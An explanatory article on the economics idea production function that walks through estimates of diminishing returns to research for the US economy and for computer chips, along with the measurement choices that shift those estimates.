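# Estimates of diminishing returns to research effort, field by field

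## The idea production function and its returns parameter

Economists who study long-run growth describe research with an equation called the idea production function. It relates a technology's growth rate to research effort and to how far the technology has already advanced. One of its parameters, the extent of diminishing returns, measures how quickly research gets harder as a field advances. Economists have estimated this parameter for computer chips, crops, companies and national economies, and the estimates differ widely. Anyone predicting how much progress extra research would produce, including research done by AI systems, has to choose one of these estimates or a similar value.

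The function is short:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × S^λ

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this idea production function the Jones law of motion, after the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 for the productivity of a whole economy. Others have since applied it to single technologies.

### What the symbols stand for

A is the technology level, the quantity that research improves. For chips, it might be the number of transistors per chip, and for a crop, it might be the yield in bushels per acre. For a national economy, it is usually total factor productivity (TFP), whose growth is output growth minus the contributions of labor and capital.

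S is research effort. Economists mostly measure it in effective researchers, the number of people that research spending could hire (spending divided by a wage).

The constant θ only converts researchers into growth. If 1,000 researchers raise A by 2 percent a year when A and λ both equal 1, then θ is 0.00002. Measuring A or S in different units would change θ but not the returns.

The exponent λ describes the returns to having more people work on the same field in the same year. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth. If λ = 3/4, it multiplies growth by 1.68, and if λ = 1/2, by only 1.41. The usual explanation for a value below 1 is that teams racing to the same discovery duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".

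The exponent β measures the extent of diminishing returns. When A rises by 1 percent, the growth rate that a given team can achieve falls by β percent (not percentage points). If A doubles, a team of the same size achieves the same growth rate as before when β is 0, half of it when β is 1, and an eighth when β is 3. In the last case, with λ = 1, the field needs eight times as many researchers to keep up its old pace.

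Research productivity is the growth rate of A divided by S, or growth per researcher. When λ = 1, it equals θ × A^(−β), so it depends only on the level of technology, A.

### What counts as one idea

The left side of the function is a growth rate, which reflects a convention for counting ideas. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), the working paper behind most of the field-level estimates, defines an idea as a proportional improvement. An idea that raises A by 1 percent adds 1 unit when A is 100 and 10 units when A is 1,000, but counts as one idea in both cases, so a constant flow of ideas means exponential growth. Bloom and his coauthors concede that this is only a convenient definition, and that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

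A short comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepts that research gets harder under this specification but questions why research should be judged that way. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the debate for the OECD, Clancy finds considerable agreement about the data, but notes that the agreement concerns progress measured in a particular way.

How much the convention matters depends on β. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, points out that the same function can be written for the absolute yearly increase in A, with an exponent on A of φ = 1 − β. If β is between 0 and 1, φ is positive, so percentage gains get harder while absolute gains get easier, and someone who counts bushels or dollars would reach the opposite conclusion from someone who counts percentages. If β is above 1, both get harder. Jones puts β for the US economy at roughly 3, which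 makes φ about −2, so the objection is weak there. It is much stronger for a field with a β of, say, 0.5.

The choice of A also affects the size of β. If an agronomist tracked the square of the yield instead of the yield, every growth rate would double and β would halve, even though the crops were the same. Erdil and his coauthors suggest choosing a version of A that should eventually grow exponentially when research effort does. This narrows the options but doesn't always leave only one.

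### Constant effort or growing effort

For much of growth theory, the question is whether β is zero. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1989, published as a journal article in 1990) presents the classic model with β = 0 and λ = 1. One of its main conclusions is that the stock of human capital, meaning the skills of the workforce, determines the growth rate. In this model, if 1,000 researchers produce 2 percent growth this year, they will produce 2 percent every year, however advanced technology becomes, and 2,000 researchers will produce 4 percent. A subsidy that permanently enlarges the research workforce therefore raises the growth rate permanently.

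Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that this prediction does not fit the record of industrialized economies, where research effort had grown enormously without a corresponding rise in growth rates. He modified Romer's model so that β is above zero and a constant number of researchers no longer sustains a constant growth rate.

If A starts at 1 and initially grows 2 percent a year, with λ = 1 and the number of researchers fixed for 50 years, integrating the function gives A^β = 1 + β × 0.02 × years when β is above zero and exponential growth when β is zero.

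| β | A after 50 years | Growth rate by then | Researchers needed to restore 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.72 | 2.0% | the original number |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.0% | 2 times as many |
| 3 | 1.59 | 0.5% | 4 times as many |

Progress never stops in any of the rows. With β above zero it slows, and only a growing research effort can prevent that.

How fast effort has to grow follows in a few steps. Suppose A grows at a constant rate. The left side of the function is then constant, so the product A^(−β) × S^λ on the right must be constant too. The first factor shrinks at β times the growth rate of A, and the second rises at λ times the growth rate of S. For the product to stay put, the two must cancel, which means β × growth of A = λ × growth of S. Rearranged:

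growth of A = λ × growth of S / β

With λ = 1 and β = 3, research effort that grows by 4.5 percent a year supports technology growth of 1.5 percent. If effort growth falls to 3 percent, technology growth eventually settles at 1 percent. If A temporarily grows faster than its long-run rate, the drag from A^(−β) increases faster than new researchers can offset it, and growth falls back to that rate.

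The returns ratio, r, is λ/β. In steady growth it equals output growth divided by effort growth, so if r is one third, each 1% increase in effort raises technology by a third of a percent.

For policy, this means that a one-off increase in the share of people who do research raises the level of A but not its long-run growth rate. With λ = 1 and β = 3, doubling that share eventually leaves A 26 percent higher than it would have been (2 to the power 1/3), growing at the same rate as before. Long-run growth also ends up tied to population growth, because the research workforce cannot outgrow the population forever, a result Jones reached in 1995. But in his 2021 paper, Jones attributes only around 20 percent of US growth since 1950 to population growth. He attributes the rest to more schooling, better allocation of resources and a rising share of effort going into research, and he expects those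 sources to run down.

### Two simple ways to estimate β

There are two shortcuts for getting β out of data, and both assume λ = 1.

One way to estimate diminishing returns is to divide the growth rate of research effort by the growth rate of output, which rearranges the steady-growth formula. Erdil and colleagues call the inverse, output growth divided by effort growth, the naive estimate of r.

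The other way to estimate β is to divide the rate at which research productivity falls by the growth rate of output. This works because research productivity equals θ × A^(−β) when λ = 1, so it falls at β times the growth rate of A. Bloom and his coauthors use this method for their table of β across fields.

The two estimates agree when the growth rate of A is constant. Research productivity is growth divided by effort, so with constant growth it falls exactly as fast as effort rises. The productivity-based estimate is higher than the other if growth slows over the period, because research productivity then falls faster than effort rises, and lower if growth speeds up.

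When growth is far from steady, the two estimates of β can differ greatly. In the last row of the table above, β is 3 by construction. Effort did not grow, so dividing effort growth by output growth gives β = 0. Research productivity fell to a quarter while A rose to 1.59, and dividing the rate of that fall by the rate of that rise gives the correct 3. But the productivity-based estimate depends heavily on the growth rates at the beginning and end of the period, and growth rates fluctuate. Erdil and his coauthors consider the ratio of effort growth to output growth good enough for back-of-the-envelope work. By their derivation, it works best in steady exponential growth and reasonably well when effort rises throughout and λ is large, but it can mislead when λ is small.

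If λ is not 1, both shortcuts give the wrong value for β. In steady growth they give β/λ, the inverse of r. Data from a period of steady growth therefore cannot distinguish a field where ideas run out quickly from one where researchers mostly duplicate each other's work.

Bloom and colleagues give several decent reasons for using λ = 1 as a benchmark, though these do not show that λ is 1. Dividing research spending by a wage gives less weight to less talented, lower-paid researchers, so the measure of S already reflects part of the crowding. A lower λ would shrink the measured fall in research productivity but would not generally turn it into a rise. Duplication may be severe when a field doubles in a year but mild when it doubles over decades. Economists also have not agreed on another value, and Michael Kremer has even considered a λ above 1, on the grounds that researchers benefit from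 a larger network.

### The United States since the 1930s

The US economy as a whole is the standard example. The working paper measures output as average TFP growth in each decade, using official statistics since 1950 and data from the economic historian Robert Gordon for the 1930s and 1940s. It measures research effort as national investment in "intellectual property products" divided by the earnings of college-educated men. This investment is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films.

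From the 1930s to the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3 percent a year, while research productivity fell 41-fold, or 5.1 percent a year. Research productivity fell by more than effort rose because TFP growth also slowed, to a little over half its 1930s rate by the end of the period.

TFP growth averaged about 1.5 percent a year. Dividing effort growth by TFP growth gives 4.3/1.5, or 2.9. Dividing the fall in research productivity by TFP growth gives 5.1/1.5, or 3.4, which is the figure in the 2017 working paper. The two estimates differ because growth slowed. With a β of 3.4, the steady-growth formula implies that effort growth of 4.3 percent could support only about 1.3 percent TFP growth in the long run, so the model would predict some slowdown.

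The published version of the paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020, American Economic Review), gives a somewhat lower estimate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) quotes it as 3.1 for 1930 to 2015. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) takes a returns ratio of about 0.32 from the same data, which is the reciprocal of 3.1.

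The published article also has a version with λ = 3/4, for which MacAskill and Moorhouse give a β of 2.4. This makes r 0.75/2.4, or 0.31, which is nearly unchanged, so the choice between the two pairs of values makes almost no difference for a question about steady growth. It makes a large difference for a sudden jump in effort, because λ determines the immediate response and β has an effect only as A rises.

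According to the working paper's summary, research productivity in the US economy halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant. The decline was uneven. Research productivity rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, when TFP growth recovered, and fell only by a factor of 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s. Between the 1960s and the 2000s it fell by a factor of 8. Measured from mid-decade to mid-decade, the decline is about 2.6 percent a year over the shorter period and 5 percent over the longer one, so the estimate depends heavily on the starting decade. A ratio of two averages also has no margin of error attached, and estimating one requires a statistical model.

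The true number could differ from 3 for several reasons. New ideas account for only part of TFP growth. Some of it comes from workers and capital moving to firms that use them better, and Erdil and colleagues note that accounting for this separately leaves slower growth in A and hence lower returns to research. If ideas accounted for 1 percentage point of the 1.5 percent growth, for example, the ratio of effort growth to output growth would rise from 2.9 to 4.3. The effort series also covers only American research, while American productivity draws on discoveries made abroad as well. Jones warns against fitting the model to single countries for this reason, though the problem is worse for Luxembourg or Singapore than for the United States. Bloom and his coauthors think reasonable changes to either series would leave the downward trend in place, which seems right given the 41-fold fall, but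 the value of β is less certain than its sign.

Both shortcuts attribute the entire fall in research productivity to the rise in A, but Bloom and his coauthors mention two other possible causes. Established firms may have shifted their research toward defending market positions, and a smaller share of national income may be going into publicly funded basic research. To the extent that either happened, the estimate of 3.1 overstates how much harder ideas have become to find.

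### Why the national figure is not enough

Even a perfectly measured national series could mislead, because an economy has many products and keeps adding new ones. This cuts in two directions.

US data contradict the idea that research has diminishing returns within each product line but not across the whole economy. This could happen if people kept growth going by inventing new lines, as they did with steam power, electric power, the combustion engine and the semiconductor. Studies of single products would then show diminishing returns even if the economy as a whole had none. In the extreme case, no product ever improves and all growth comes from adding products, so A is the number of product lines. Constant research productivity would mean that a constant number of researchers keeps A growing exponentially. In the US, growth slowed even though research effort rose to 23 times its earlier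 level.

The opposite possibility is harder to rule out with national data. In the late 1990s, several economists, among them Pietro Peretto, Alwyn Young and Peter Howitt, argued that research productivity might be constant within each product line even while the national numbers show it falling sharply. Suppose an economy has 100 products, each with 10 researchers who improve it by 2 percent a year. The economy then grows to 2,300 products, still with 10 researchers each and still improving by 2 percent a year. The total number of researchers has risen 23-fold, but average quality grows no faster than before. The method applied to the United States would show a 23-fold fall in research productivity, even though productivity within each product line has not changed.

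This works only if the number of products grows about as fast as the number of researchers. That is plausible, since Peretto cites a literature in which product variety and population rise together, over time and across countries. The condition matters a lot because, if β is zero within each product line, a lasting increase in researchers per product would raise growth permanently.

To find out, Bloom and his coauthors held the product fixed, comparing the growth rate of a single technology with the effort that went into that technology alone. In the imaginary economy above, this comparison would show 10 researchers and 2 percent growth at both dates, so β would be zero. If effort per field has risen while progress has not sped up, the proliferation of products cannot be the explanation.

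Bloom and colleagues acknowledge in their working paper that research on existing products might face diminishing returns everywhere while the invention of new products does not. This would require that the number of people inventing new products has stayed constant and that the whole increase in research has gone into improving old ones. Neither the national series nor any number of field studies could detect this. Bloom and colleagues think this unlikely, since they know of no growth model in which a growing population would keep a constant number of people on the one kind of research that never gets harder.

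## How research effort is counted

Economists turn research spending into a quantity of effort by dividing it by a deflator, a series of wages or prices. At a wage of $100,000, spending of $500 million counts as 5,000 effective researchers, whatever mix of people, machines and materials the money bought.

The wage deflator affects β only through its growth rate. Doubling the wage in every year would halve effort in every year and leave β unchanged. But if the wage grew one percentage point faster, effort would grow one point more slowly and β would fall.

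### The wage deflator

Bloom and colleagues take their graduate wage from the Census Bureau's Current Population Survey, using the average personal income of men with at least a bachelor's degree. Before 1991, the category is men with four or more years of college. The figures for 1939 to 1967 come from a historical compendium, and for the 1930s they extrapolate backward using nominal GDP per person.

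Suppose a field's research spending grows 8 percent a year in current dollars, wages grow 5 percent, goods prices grow 3 percent, and the technology level A grows a steady 1.5 percent. With λ = 1, β is the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of A. Dividing spending by the wage gives effort growth of 3 percent a year and a β of 3/1.5, or 2.0. Dividing it by the price index instead gives effort growth of 5 percent and a β of 5/1.5, or 3.3.

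The two estimates of β differ by the growth of wages relative to prices (2 points) divided by the growth of A. An error of one point in effort growth shifts β by 1 divided by the growth rate of A in percent, which is 0.67 in this example. For computer chips, where transistor counts grow about 35 percent a year, the shift is only 0.03. The choice of deflator therefore matters a great deal for slow-moving technologies and whole economies, but very little for chips.

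### Why a wage, when laboratories also buy equipment

If research used only people, a wage would be the right deflator. Laboratories also buy machines and materials, which could favor a price index. The case for still using a wage comes from the "lab equipment" model in growth theory, in which research uses part of the economy's general output instead of people's time alone.

In the simplest version, each unit of goods spent on research adds the same absolute amount to A, however advanced technology already is. Suppose a constant population spends a constant share of output on research, and A is growing 2 percent a year. Output per worker rises in proportion to A, so total output and the research budget also grow 2 percent a year in real terms. The larger budget makes the yearly increase in A 2 percent larger than the year before, which is just enough to keep A growing at 2 percent. Research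 never gets harder in the sense that a constant population can sustain exponential growth forever.

An economist who divided research spending by goods prices would not see this. Her measure of effort would rise 2 percent a year while the growth of A stayed the same, so she would find research productivity falling 2 percent a year and put β at 1. Wages in this model rise with output per worker, also at 2 percent. Dividing by the wage gives constant effort, constant research productivity and the correct β of 0. If R is real research spending, w the real wage and c a constant, the model's equation is:

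growth of A = (c × w/A) × (R/w)

The first bracket is research productivity, which is constant because w rises in step with A. The second is the number of effective researchers. Bloom and colleagues extend the argument to economies with many products, where it still holds if the number of products grows as fast as the population. In some versions, wages also rise because variety increases. Measured research productivity would then rise if research never got harder, so a measured fall is still evidence that research did get harder.

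The wage deflator is the right one for asking whether a fixed number of people could keep a technology growing exponentially. Measuring growth in the physical quantity of research inputs requires a price index, which usually gives a higher β. Both answers are valid, but a β estimated from price-deflated spending should not be used to calculate how many researchers a field needs.

### GDP per person, research prices and headcounts

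The table below extends the example to other measures of effort. The growth rates for GDP per person, research prices and headcount are assumptions, chosen to be plausible alongside the others.

| Measure of effort | Growth of deflator | Growth of effort | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount of researchers | none needed | 2.5% | 1.7 |
| Spending divided by graduate wage | 5% | 3% | 2.0 |
| Spending divided by GDP per person | 4.5% | 3.5% | 2.3 |
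| Spending divided by research price index | 4% | 4% | 2.7 |
| Spending divided by goods prices | 3% | 5% | 3.3 |

GDP per person is a legitimate substitute for the wage because wages follow output per worker in the model. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, which would make the average graduate wage rise too slowly and measured effort rise too fast. GDP per person avoids this problem because it covers everybody, but it misses any rise in what a graduate of given ability earns relative to everyone else. Bloom and colleagues repeated all their calculations using GDP per person and got similar results.

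A research price index tracks the prices of what laboratories buy, including salaries, so it normally rises faster than goods prices and more slowly than wages.

A headcount needs no deflator, but it leaves out equipment and counts all researchers equally. It also requires deciding who is a researcher. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, count college graduates in science and engineering or related jobs who name research or development as their main activity. Job titles alone would be a poor guide, since in a third of science and engineering occupations fewer than 40 percent of workers meet this definition. Company surveys also have gaps. Firms outside manufacturing report only 30 percent of US research and development, and Walmart reports none despite its history of rapid growth.

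US data show the same ordering as the invented example. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, report growth rates for 1968 to 2019. The number of researchers grew 2.1 percent a year, spending divided by the research wage 2.45 percent, and inflation-adjusted spending 3.3 percent. Patents in force grew 2.4 percent a year. If patents in force measure the technology level A, dividing the fall in research productivity by the growth of A gives a β of about 0.5 with the number of researchers, 0.7 with spending divided by the wage, and 1.1 with inflation-adjusted spending. Patents are a debatable measure of technology, but changing only the measure of effort roughly doubles β.

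### If new researchers are less able than earlier ones

A field that expands may have to hire less able researchers. Measuring effort by research spending adjusts for this, since less able researchers earn less, but Ekerdt and Wu point out that dividing spending by an average wage cancels the adjustment.

Suppose 100 equally able researchers each earn $100,000. The field then hires 100 more who are half as able and earn $50,000 each. Spending rises from $10 million to $15 million, which correctly reflects a 50 percent increase in effort. But the average wage has fallen to $75,000, so dividing spending by the average wage gives 200 researchers, which is just the headcount. The right deflator is the pay of a researcher of constant ability, still $100,000 here, but nobody can observe it without first knowing how average ability has changed.

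Bloom and colleagues use the wage of all male graduates, not of researchers, so their adjustment would still work if only researchers had become less able. But Ekerdt and Wu attribute almost all of the decline in researchers' average ability to the expansion of college education, which would lower the average for all graduates too. In their data, the share of American workers with a degree rose from about 10 percent in 1960 to 37 percent in 2017. Researchers rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent of the labor force but fell as a share of graduates.

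The estimate of how far ability fell comes from a model, fitted to earnings, in which people choose whether to attend college and then whether to do research. It depends mainly on two patterns. First, the spread of earnings among graduates widened as college expanded, which in the model is a sign that less able people were joining the group. Second, graduates who left research had been earning about 8 percent less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the borderline of a research career are less able than the average researcher.

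The model implies that the average ability of US researchers fell 48.9 percent between 1960 and 2017, or about 1.2 percent a year. The number of researchers grew about 2.6 percent a year, so effort adjusted for ability grew about 1.4 percent a year. With TFP growth of 1.5 percent, β falls from 1.72 to 0.93. In a standard growth model with population growing 1 percent a year, the lower β raises long-run income growth from 0.58 to 1.08 percent.

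These figures are not directly comparable with the β of about 3 from Bloom and colleagues. Ekerdt and Wu get 1.72 even without the ability adjustment, because they use a headcount and start in 1960. Subtracting 1.2 percentage points from the 4.3 percent effort growth in the older series gives a fairer comparison, lowering the ratio of effort growth to TFP growth from 2.9 to 2.1. This assumes that ability fell as fast before 1960 as it did afterward, which nobody has estimated.

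In a later version of the paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) estimate that ability fell by 52.6 percent between 1960 and 2021, and adjusting earnings for gender and race barely changes the estimate. They also add evidence that does not depend on earnings. American scientists and engineers in a younger cohort scored lower on a standard aptitude test than those in an older one, while other workers showed no such change. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. The patent evidence is weaker because newer inventors may have more to learn before they become productive, which would reflect ideas getting harder to find rather than falling ability.

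The size of the estimated fall in ability depends on the strong assumption that the whole increase in the spread of graduates' earnings since 1960 came from changes in who became a graduate or a researcher. Earnings also spread out among workers without degrees, though by less, so part of the increase among graduates probably had other causes. According to the 2026 version's sensitivity figures, a 1 percent error in the measured increase for both researchers and other graduates would change the estimated fall by about 1.5 percent. If a fifth of the increase had other causes, the fall would be roughly a third smaller. Some decline seems likely, but a β as low as 0.93 depends on accepting the full estimate.

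Whether to adjust for falling researcher ability depends on the question. Ekerdt and Wu call the effect transitional because it ends once the share of people doing research stops rising. A λ below 1, by contrast, reduces returns whenever the number of researchers grows, even if their share of the population stays constant. A country that plans to draw more of its population into research will face falling ability again and should allow for it. If the extra researchers are as able as the existing ones, the lower β applies.

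### If equipment is the scarce input

Growiec and colleagues object that counting only people, or converting all research inputs into an equivalent number of people, hides the role of research capital, the stock of laboratories, computers and instruments. They estimated the size of this stock over time from official investment data, assuming it loses 15 percent of its value each year, and also estimated how easily researchers and capital can replace each other.

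They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and equipment is 0.7 to 0.8. If equipment becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to researchers, laboratories cut equipment per researcher by only 7 or 8 percent. Any value below 1 makes the two inputs complements, so adding researchers without adding equipment soon achieves little. With an elasticity of 0.75 and equal weights on the two inputs, ten times as many researchers using the same equipment would produce about 2.5 times as many ideas, and no number of researchers could produce more than 8 times as many. In the idea production function, this kind of shortage appears as a low λ when only the number of researchers jumps.

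The paper concludes that finding ideas requires better equipment but has not become harder, and that the effective supply of research capital has lagged behind that of research labor. If so, an economist who counts only people would mistake a shortage of equipment for diminishing returns and overestimate β.

The growth rates in the same paper make this hard to accept as an explanation for falling research productivity. Research capital grew 3.4 percent a year, faster than the number of researchers, so counting it as an input makes total effort grow faster and raises β. Weighting the two inputs equally raises β from 0.5, the value based on headcount and patents in force, to 0.8. The optimistic result comes largely from measuring output as the number of new patent applications rather than as the ratio of applications to patents in force. Applications per effective researcher rose 0.7 percent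 a year, but that ratio per effective researcher fell 1.6 percent a year. The capital series also measures equipment imperfectly, because national accounts value research investment at cost, including salaries.

*The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* (2024), a US Census Bureau working paper, also finds that research labor and capital are complements. It attributes at least 77 percent of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to inputs other than labor, which grew much faster than the research workforce. A β based on headcount is therefore probably too low as a measure of the returns to all research inputs together. This applies to Ekerdt and Wu's 0.93, which adjusts the headcount for ability but leaves out equipment.

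### Where a field begins and ends

Every estimate for a single field also depends on which research is counted as part of it. A count that misses half of the relevant work still gives the correct growth rate of effort if it misses the same share every year. The omission distorts the estimate only if that share changes, either because coverage changes or because the missing research grows at a different rate.

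| Problem with the count | Estimated β |
|---|---|
| Early research is missing, but later research is not | too high |
| The count includes work with other aims, which grew faster | too high |
| The count omits relevant work that grew faster | too low |
| The count omits relevant work that grew more slowly | too high |
| Results take years, and effort growth recently sped up | too high |
| Results take years, and effort growth recently slowed down | too low |

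Companies that diversify often make a field's research effort hard to measure. Suppose 80 percent of a firm's research initially concerns the field and grows 3 percent a year, while the other 20 percent serves unrelated products and grows 6 percent. Over 40 years the firm's total research grows about 4 percent a year. If the technology improves 1.5 percent a year, counting all the research gives a β of 2.6 instead of the correct 2.0. For chips, Bloom and colleagues tried several rules for dividing up company spending, and their estimates of the fall in the industry's research productivity range from 8-fold to 26-fold.

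Counts of a field's research effort can also miss ideas that come from other fields. A discovery in materials science, for example, may improve chips without appearing in any chip company's budget. Bloom and colleagues reply that such spillovers would raise measured research productivity, so they cannot explain a fall. This is right only if outside help has grown at least as fast as the field's own effort. A young industry might do 10 units of research and benefit from 90 units done elsewhere. If its own research rises 18-fold and the outside research stays constant, the total rises only 2.7-fold, from 100 to 270 units. An economist who counted only the industry's research would greatly overstate both the growth of effort and β.

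Bloom and colleagues acknowledge the risk of undercounting research in a field's early years. To limit this risk, they included chip companies that have since faded, such as Fairchild. Intel, the obvious company to look at today, accounted for only 0.4 percent of their estimate of chip research in 1971.

Pooling countries reduces the problem that discoveries made abroad pose for national estimates. In Ekerdt and Wu's figures for 18 rich countries, the number of researchers doubled between 1980 and 2010, or 2.3 percent growth a year, while TFP grew about 1 percent a year before 2000 and more slowly afterwards. The ratio of effort growth to TFP growth is therefore at least 2.3. The 18 countries exclude China and South Korea, where research grew faster, so including them would probably raise the ratio.

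A delay between research and results affects the estimate of β only when the growth rate of effort changes. If effort grows at a constant rate, effort ten years ago grew at the same rate as effort today, so β stays the same. But suppose effort grew 2 percent a year for two decades and then 6 percent a year for two more, while A grew 1.5 percent a year throughout. Over the last two decades, matching each year's progress with the same year's effort gives a β of 4.0. If results take ten years to appear, the effort behind that progress grew 4 percent a year on average, and β is 2.7.

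New technologies can also take years to spread. Growiec and colleagues cite work by Erik Brynjolfsson and his coauthors, who attribute the recent slowdown in US productivity to this delay. If they are right, TFP growth at the end of the period understates what research had already achieved, and estimates based on the fall in research productivity, such as the 3.4 for the United States, are too high.

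## Chip density and semiconductor research

The computer chip is the best-known single technology for which economists have estimated β. In 1965, Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep growing. In its usual form, Moore's law says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. According to the electronics magazine EEJournal, the industry turned the prediction into a self-fulfilling prophecy. Bloom and colleagues note that research programs often treat the doubling as a target. If firms spend as much as they need to keep up a fixed rate of progress, any increase in difficulty appears as higher spending rather than slower growth.

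### An 18-fold rise in effort

Bloom and colleagues measure output by the number of transistors on a computer's central processor. They assume that this number doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, which is growth of 35 percent a year, compounded continuously. They chose this measure, the original and most famous version of Moore's law, over computing per watt or the cost of computing.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort as the total research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world, divided by the US graduate wage. This measure rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, or 6.8 percent a year. Assuming constant output growth, research productivity fell by the same factor, halving about every ten years. Dividing 6.8 percent by the 35 percent annual growth in transistor counts gives a β of about 0.2 and a returns ratio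 r of about 5. If research productivity had stayed at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014.

β is easier to picture in doublings. Over the 43 years, the transistor count doubled 21.5 times while research effort doubled about 4.2 times, so each doubling of the count took about 14 percent more researchers than the one before. That increase is net of any help from better tools, since engineers design new chips on computers that contain earlier ones.

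### Why β is small although research productivity fell fast

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the US economy as a whole, where it fell about 5 percent a year. Yet the β for chips, 0.2, is the smallest positive value in the working paper's summary table.

Because growth was steady, the 6.8 percent decline reflects only how quickly the industry expanded its research. β depends on how much progress that expansion produced, which was 35 percent a year.

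If chip research had grown only 4.3 percent a year, like research in the US economy, a β of 0.19 implies that transistor counts would have grown about 22 percent a year and research productivity would have fallen by only 4.3 percent a year. If chips had had the economy's β of 3.4, research growth of 6.8 percent a year would have supported only 2 percent annual growth in transistor counts.

Bloom and colleagues suggest that firms kept expanding chip research because so many industries use computers. Demand for better chips grew fast enough to justify the rising cost of each improvement.

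### How patents divide up a company's research

Many chip companies also do other research, and their accounts rarely list chip research separately. Bloom and colleagues estimate the split from patents. If 20 percent of a company's recent US patents are in the international patent class for semiconductor devices, they count 20 percent of its research spending as chip research. They use a moving average of this share to smooth out yearly fluctuations.

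The narrow count weights every firm's research by the semiconductor share of its patents. This makes a large difference for Intel, where that share fell from 75 percent in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010. The broad count includes all the research of specialist chip firms such as Intel and applies patent shares only to conglomerates such as IBM, Toshiba and Samsung. The broad count appears to be the baseline. Two further versions halve the weight of conglomerates and of newer firms that focus on memory or on chips for cars and televisions, because even their semiconductor patents may have little to do with Moore's law.

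The table gives β for each version, assuming 35 percent growth in transistor counts throughout.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Yearly fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 0.14 |
| Narrow, conglomerates at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 0.16 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.19 |
| Broad, conglomerates at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 0.22 |
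| Intel only (narrow) | 347-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 |
| Intel and its rival AMD (narrow) | 352-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 |

The largest rise in effort is 44 times the smallest, but the largest β is less than three times the smallest. β varies less because it depends on yearly growth rates, and over 43 years even a large difference in the total rise changes the yearly rate by only a few percentage points.

Halving the weight of conglomerates raises the estimated growth of research effort because they made up a larger share of the total in 1971 than in 2014. The adjustment therefore reduces the starting figure by a larger percentage than the final one.

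The Intel figures are a poor guide to the field. Intel was three years old in 1971, so most of the 347-fold increase reflects its growth from a start-up into a very large company. The Intel-only count also leaves out other firms' research, which contributed to the progress of the early 1970s.

Using patent shares also has a weakness, because it assumes that every patent a firm files is equally expensive. If Intel began patenting more software and circuit designs, its semiconductor share would fall even if its spending on shrinking transistors stayed the same. The narrow count would then understate the growth in research effort, and the estimate of 0.14 would be too low.

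### Disputes over which research to count

A 2020 post on the blog Nintil reviewed the company data and questioned several of the choices, including the omission of Nvidia and the inclusion of Broadcom and Analog Devices, on the grounds that neither of those two is likely to have ever set a record for transistor counts. Intel's spending is by far the largest in the later years.

Nintil also considers whether Intel simply became worse at research. Between 1996 and 2015, Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold and AMD's 2.4-fold. But in the years after 2016, AMD's processors became about six times as fast on a standard test, while Intel's became 1.5 times as fast. This comparison is weak evidence, since AMD started far behind and may have learned from Intel. AMD also pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its chips, so AMD's budget leaves out much of the research behind them.

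To separate manufacturing from chip design, Nintil recalculated effort using only TSMC and the equipment suppliers. Their spending rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or 8.1-fold after dividing by the wage. Nintil concludes that the original result stands because the narrow count also rose 8-fold, but that rise took 43 years rather than 20. Effort at TSMC and its suppliers grew about 10.5 percent a year, which gives a β of 0.30 if transistor counts kept doubling every two years. The higher value may partly reflect TSMC's growth from a small base, as with Intel.

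The count also leaves out government-funded research. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Sparking Innovation* (2020) sets out to estimate how federal spending on chip research affects private research, and how private research affects Moore's law. If public research had equaled company research in 1971 but was only a tenth of company research in 2014, total effort would have risen about 10-fold instead of 18-fold, and β would be 0.15.

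Even the original team's estimate of the growth in chip researchers changed substantially. The blog post *Report from NBER* (2017) quotes the abstract of an early draft, which put the increase at more than 75-fold. By September 2017 the estimate was 18-fold. A 75-fold increase over the same 43 years would give a β of 0.29.

None of these changes makes research productivity constant. A Nintil post reached the same conclusion after trying different firms and deflators, but it suggests that the problem may be with growth models that assume constant research productivity.

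### Transistor counts as a measure of progress

Other critics accept how effort is counted but object to how output is measured. According to Clancy's OECD review, Kressel agrees that doubling the number of transistors has become harder. But he points out that much chip research now has other aims, such as energy efficiency, and argues that overall progress remains strong.

For this argument to explain the whole decline, the share of chip research aimed at fitting in more transistors would have had to fall sharply. If it was 100 percent in 1970, Clancy calculates in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, it would have had to be about 5 percent by 2015. Clancy finds such a large shift hard to believe. A smaller shift would still change the estimate of β. If the share fell from 100 percent to 50 percent, the relevant effort rose 9-fold, and β is 0.15.

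Kressel assumes that a broader measure of output would show faster progress, but it could show slower progress. Nintil calls transistor counts the most optimistic version of Moore's law, because other measures, such as the speed of a single processor core, have slowed more. Using one of those measures as the output would give a higher β.

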